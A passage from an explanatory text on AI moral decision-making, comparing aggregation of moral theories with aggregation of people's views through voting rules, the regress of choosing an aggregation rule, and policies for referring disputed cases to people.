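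People can also manipulate an aggregate without lying. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum 2024) lists ways to do this, including loaded questions, gerrymandering and killing people who hold rival views. An AI that follows the values of everyone currently alive might reward the killing.

Moral theories can't misreport their rankings, and killing every utilitarian wouldn't weaken the arguments for utilitarianism. A manipulator would have to influence the AI itself, for example with one-sided arguments or appeals to authority, which often sway existing models. Success would also have a larger effect than misreporting a single rating. Reporting a 0 instead of a 3 changes an average of 1,000 ratings by 0.003 points, whereas persuading a single judge can change the whole verdict. If many organisations use copies of that judge, the same trick may work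 on every copy.

### Why social aggregation cannot replace moral reasoning

Baum and Slavkovik divide an AI's moral decision into three stages. In *evaluation*, it identifies the morally relevant considerations and uses them to compare its options. In *assessment*, it sorts the options into permissible and impermissible ones. In *decision*, it selects a permissible option and carries it out. Several kinds of aggregation can enter this process:

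- *Moral aggregation* combines the considerations that bear on an option, such as a child's dignity and the historical record.
- *Uncertainty aggregation* combines evaluations across the possible facts and the possible moral standpoints.
- *Social aggregation* combines the judgments or preferences of different people.

For uncertainty aggregation, they use expected choiceworthiness, averaged over facts and moral theories together, as Carr does.

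They set four conditions for moral aggregation with numerical values: the total for a single value is that value, adding a neutral value changes nothing, adding a good one raises the total, and raising one value never lowers the total. Simple addition satisfies all four. One of the methods they illustrate violates the third because it scores an option only by its most decisive consideration, so adding a lesser advantage makes no difference.

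The verdict on the photograph depends on these choices. If a permissible option needs at least two favourable marks, keeping the post is the only permissible option. If a single unfavourable mark rules an option out, neither option is permissible. Baum and Slavkovik suggest that the AI could then choose the less objectionable option, ask people or defer the decision.

Many alignment researchers hope to avoid such questions by aggregating people's judgments, but Baum and Slavkovik argue that this only moves the moral choices elsewhere, often where they are harder to see. For example, suppose the company polls its users and 60% want to keep the post. The company has already decided that its users should have a say, that the woman in the photograph should have no special say, and that 60% is enough. Each user also did their own moral and uncertainty aggregation when they weighed dignity against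 history and guessed who would see the post, but the company received only their votes.

This is a good argument against treating social aggregation as neutral, but it does not show that an AI should rely on its own judgment instead. The AI's moral aggregation also needs thresholds and weights that somebody has to justify, and Baum and Slavkovik think machines need both kinds of aggregation. They also argue that some decisions belong to individuals. A person who considers nudity wrong may want her phone to block nude images, and they think a rule based on many users' views would violate her autonomy.

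### The case for a single judge

An AI can revise its credences directly in response to arguments, whereas the result of a vote changes only after enough voters change their minds. Overruling a moral theory wrongs nobody, so the AI can also choose its aggregation rule for accuracy alone.

This matters most if moral questions have correct answers. *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (Robinson, 2023) contrasts "epistemic solutions", which treat the details of a disagreement as evidence about the moral truth, with political solutions, which look for a fair compromise. On an epistemic approach, a credence of 0.4 in consequentialism is an estimate that can be more or less accurate, whereas a 40% vote share only measures how many people support the theory.

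But the same aim can be a reason to consult people. Conitzer and colleagues appeal to research on voting about factual questions, and think that diverse participants are less likely to overlook something important. The classic argument is Condorcet's. If three people each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, their majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 people, the figure is about 98%. Using 101 copies of one AI would improve accuracy far less, because the copies would tend to make the same mistakes.

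People's moral errors are not independent either, since people share cultures and prejudices. Even if they were independent, a majority of 101 people would be right only about 2% of the time if each person had a 40% chance of being right. Seth Baum adds that claiming crowds give better moral answers requires a standard of "better" that does not come from the crowd. So the argument from accuracy supports an AI that treats people's views as evidence and judges how reliable they are, not one that ignores them.

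If there are no moral truths, the case for a single judge is weaker. The AI can still detect factual errors and inconsistencies, but there are no moral truths for its moral credences to match.

### The case for asking people

Conitzer and colleagues expect social choice to make AI systems fairer and more widely accepted, as well as more accurate. Fairness and acceptance matter here because decisions can harm people, but not moral theories. For example, an applicant may lose a job because of the hiring assistant's decision, while overruling consequentialism does it no harm.

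Suppose the assistant uses the Borda rule and has credences of 0.34 in virtue theory, 0.34 in non-consequentialism and 0.32 in consequentialism, instead of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. B now gets the job, with 102 points to A's 100 and C's 98. If the arguments in moral philosophy don't show that 0.4 is a better credence in consequentialism than 0.32, B originally lost the job because of an unjustified number. Critics find the same arbitrariness in social aggregation, and it makes no difference to B whether the number came from an AI's reasoning or from a poll. If every employer uses the same assistant, all of B's applications will also be judged with the same credences, whereas human managers at least have different biases.

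A vote might treat B just as arbitrarily. But if the voting rule is public, B can check who voted and how the company counted the votes, and can campaign to change the rule. The company could also publish the AI's credences and aggregation rule, which would make the AI's judgment easier to challenge. Even then, B could only offer arguments, and the AI would decide whether they succeeded. In a vote that includes B, B's view counts even if nobody else finds it persuasive.

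Baum thinks this procedural argument gives social choice only weak support. Designers still decide for themselves whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them, and they can't consult most of the people a powerful AI affects. He concedes that social choice may reduce how much designers impose their own views. That seems worthwhile, even though the result isn't neutral.

Conitzer and colleagues also describe an approach between these two. People would rank an AI's possible answers and say how well each satisfies the principles on a fixed list. The AI would learn to rate answers by each principle separately and then learn how to combine the ratings, with the principles taking the place of voters. This gives people influence and keeps their reasons visible, but someone still has to choose the principles and decide whose rankings to collect.

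Fairness and accuracy do not settle the choice between the two approaches. In a poster, Robinson argues that one can defend both political and epistemic solutions on grounds of procedural justice or closeness to the moral truth, and concludes that designers take a moral risk whichever they choose.

### A rule for choosing the rule

An AI that is combining theories or people's views may be unsure which aggregation rule is correct. It could treat the rules as voters. In the example with 23 voters, the Borda rule returns C > B > A, instant runoff returns A > B > C, and Ranked Pairs returns B > C > A. If the AI gives the three rules equal credence, B beats each of the other options by two rules to one.

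Going up a level produced a winner here, but it might not have. If the three rules had returned the hiring assistant's original rankings, the AI would have another cycle. It also needs a reason to use majority voting among the rules. If it is unsure about that too, it needs a third level, and so on.

*The AI-design regress* (Robinson, 2025) shows that designers face a similar regress when people disagree about the right method as well as the verdict. Robinson finds existing proposals for where to stop the regress either too arbitrary or too difficult to implement.

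Philip Trammell has proved that under some conditions the levels converge on a single answer. Suppose an option scores 1 on one moral theory and 0 on another, and the AI finds the theories equally likely. It is also evenly torn between two rules. One takes the expected score, and the other takes the average of the expected score and the worst score. The rules give the option 0.5 and 0.25. The AI then applies both rules to these two results, and repeats the process:

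| Level | Expected score | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |
| 3 | 0.344 | 0.328 |
| Limit | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The AI never becomes certain of either rule, but it can still value the option at 1/3. Trammell's theorem guarantees this kind of convergence if:

- the AI has credence in only finitely many rules, and each gives an answer in every case;
- small changes in the scores that a rule takes in cause only small changes in the scores it returns;
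- the correct rule is the same at every level;
- whenever the scores at some level differ, the option's final value lies strictly between the lowest and the highest.

The framework also assumes that all scores are on one measured scale. Trammell can drop the second and third conditions by allowing levels beyond all the finite ones.

The assumption of a measured scale excludes the hiring assistant, whose theories only rank the applicants. The last condition excludes *maximin*, the rule that scores an option by its worst possible result. Maximin can determine the outcome even if the AI has a credence of only 0.01 in it at every level. For example, an option might be worth 1 with probability 0.99 and otherwise nothing. Its expected score is multiplied by 0.99 at each level, so after 917 levels it is below 0.0001 and still falling towards zero. The AI should then prefer a guaranteed 0.0001 to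 this option, which seems absurd. Trammell admits that he can't completely rule out such rules.

Tarsney thinks the regress can stop, because at least one rule applies to agents whether or not they believe it. His candidate is the enkratic principle, roughly that rational agents act in line with their beliefs about what they have reason to do. For simplicity, he interprets it as maximising expected choiceworthiness. An agent that doubts this rule would still be irrational to violate it. This avoids an endless search for higher rules, but it doesn't give the AI a way to put its theories on a common scale.

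Weatherson agrees that some standard must apply to agents regardless of what they believe, but he thinks that standard is morality itself, so taking moral risks is not a separate wrong. He also argues that people who hedge between moral theories have the wrong motive, because they care about rightness in the abstract and not directly about the people their choices affect. If he is right, the regress never begins, but an AI that doesn't know which moral theory is true still needs some way to choose.

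### Acting alone only when the rules agree

An AI could respond to this uncertainty by acting on its own judgment only when every reasonable rule recommends the same option, and otherwise referring the choice to people. This extends Baum and Slavkovik's suggestion that an AI might ask people when it finds no permissible option. To test the policy, suppose the reasonable rules are My Favourite Theory, the Borda rule and Simpson–Kramer:

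| Case | My Favourite Theory | Borda | Simpson–Kramer | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, with rankings only | C | C | C | Hires C |
| Judge | Conviction | Retrial | Retrial | Asks people |
| Trolley, with one way to switch | Switch | Switch | Do nothing | Asks people |
| Tactical Decisions, before the new arguments | A | A | D | Asks people |

When the AI acts alone under this policy, its verdict doesn't depend on which of the three rules it uses. That removes one source of arbitrariness, but others remain. In the hiring case, the rules agree on C even though the assistant thinks it 60% likely that B is the better choice. If its credences were 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32, the Borda rule would select B and the rules would no longer agree. A more careful AI would act alone only if the rules agreed for every set of credences it considered reasonable, which would mean referring more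 cases.

Someone also has to decide which rules are reasonable. If My Favourite Theory were left off the list, the AI would order a retrial in the Judge case without asking anyone. If the hiring assistant's theories also supply scores and the list includes expected choiceworthiness, that rule recommends A, so the assistant has to ask. Any rule on the list can stop the AI from acting alone, however little credence the AI gives it, much as each member of an oligarchy has a veto under Gibbard's theorem. A long list could therefore leave the AI unable to decide much by itself.

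Referring cases to people takes time and labour. If a platform made 100,000 moderation decisions a day and referred 1% of them, reviewing those cases at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours of work a day. Until a disputed post was reviewed, the AI would have to leave it up or remove it, and either would be a temporary decision made without the agreement that the policy requires. In an emergency, such as the firefighting robot's choice between a patient and the insulin, there may be no time to ask anyone.

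The people who receive the referred cases may also disagree. The company then has to decide whom to ask, how to ask them and how to combine their answers. It can decide this in advance and publish the procedure, so that people know how it will treat them and can object. But it will need the procedure most often when reasonable rules already disagree, and its choice of rule is especially likely to determine the result in those cases.
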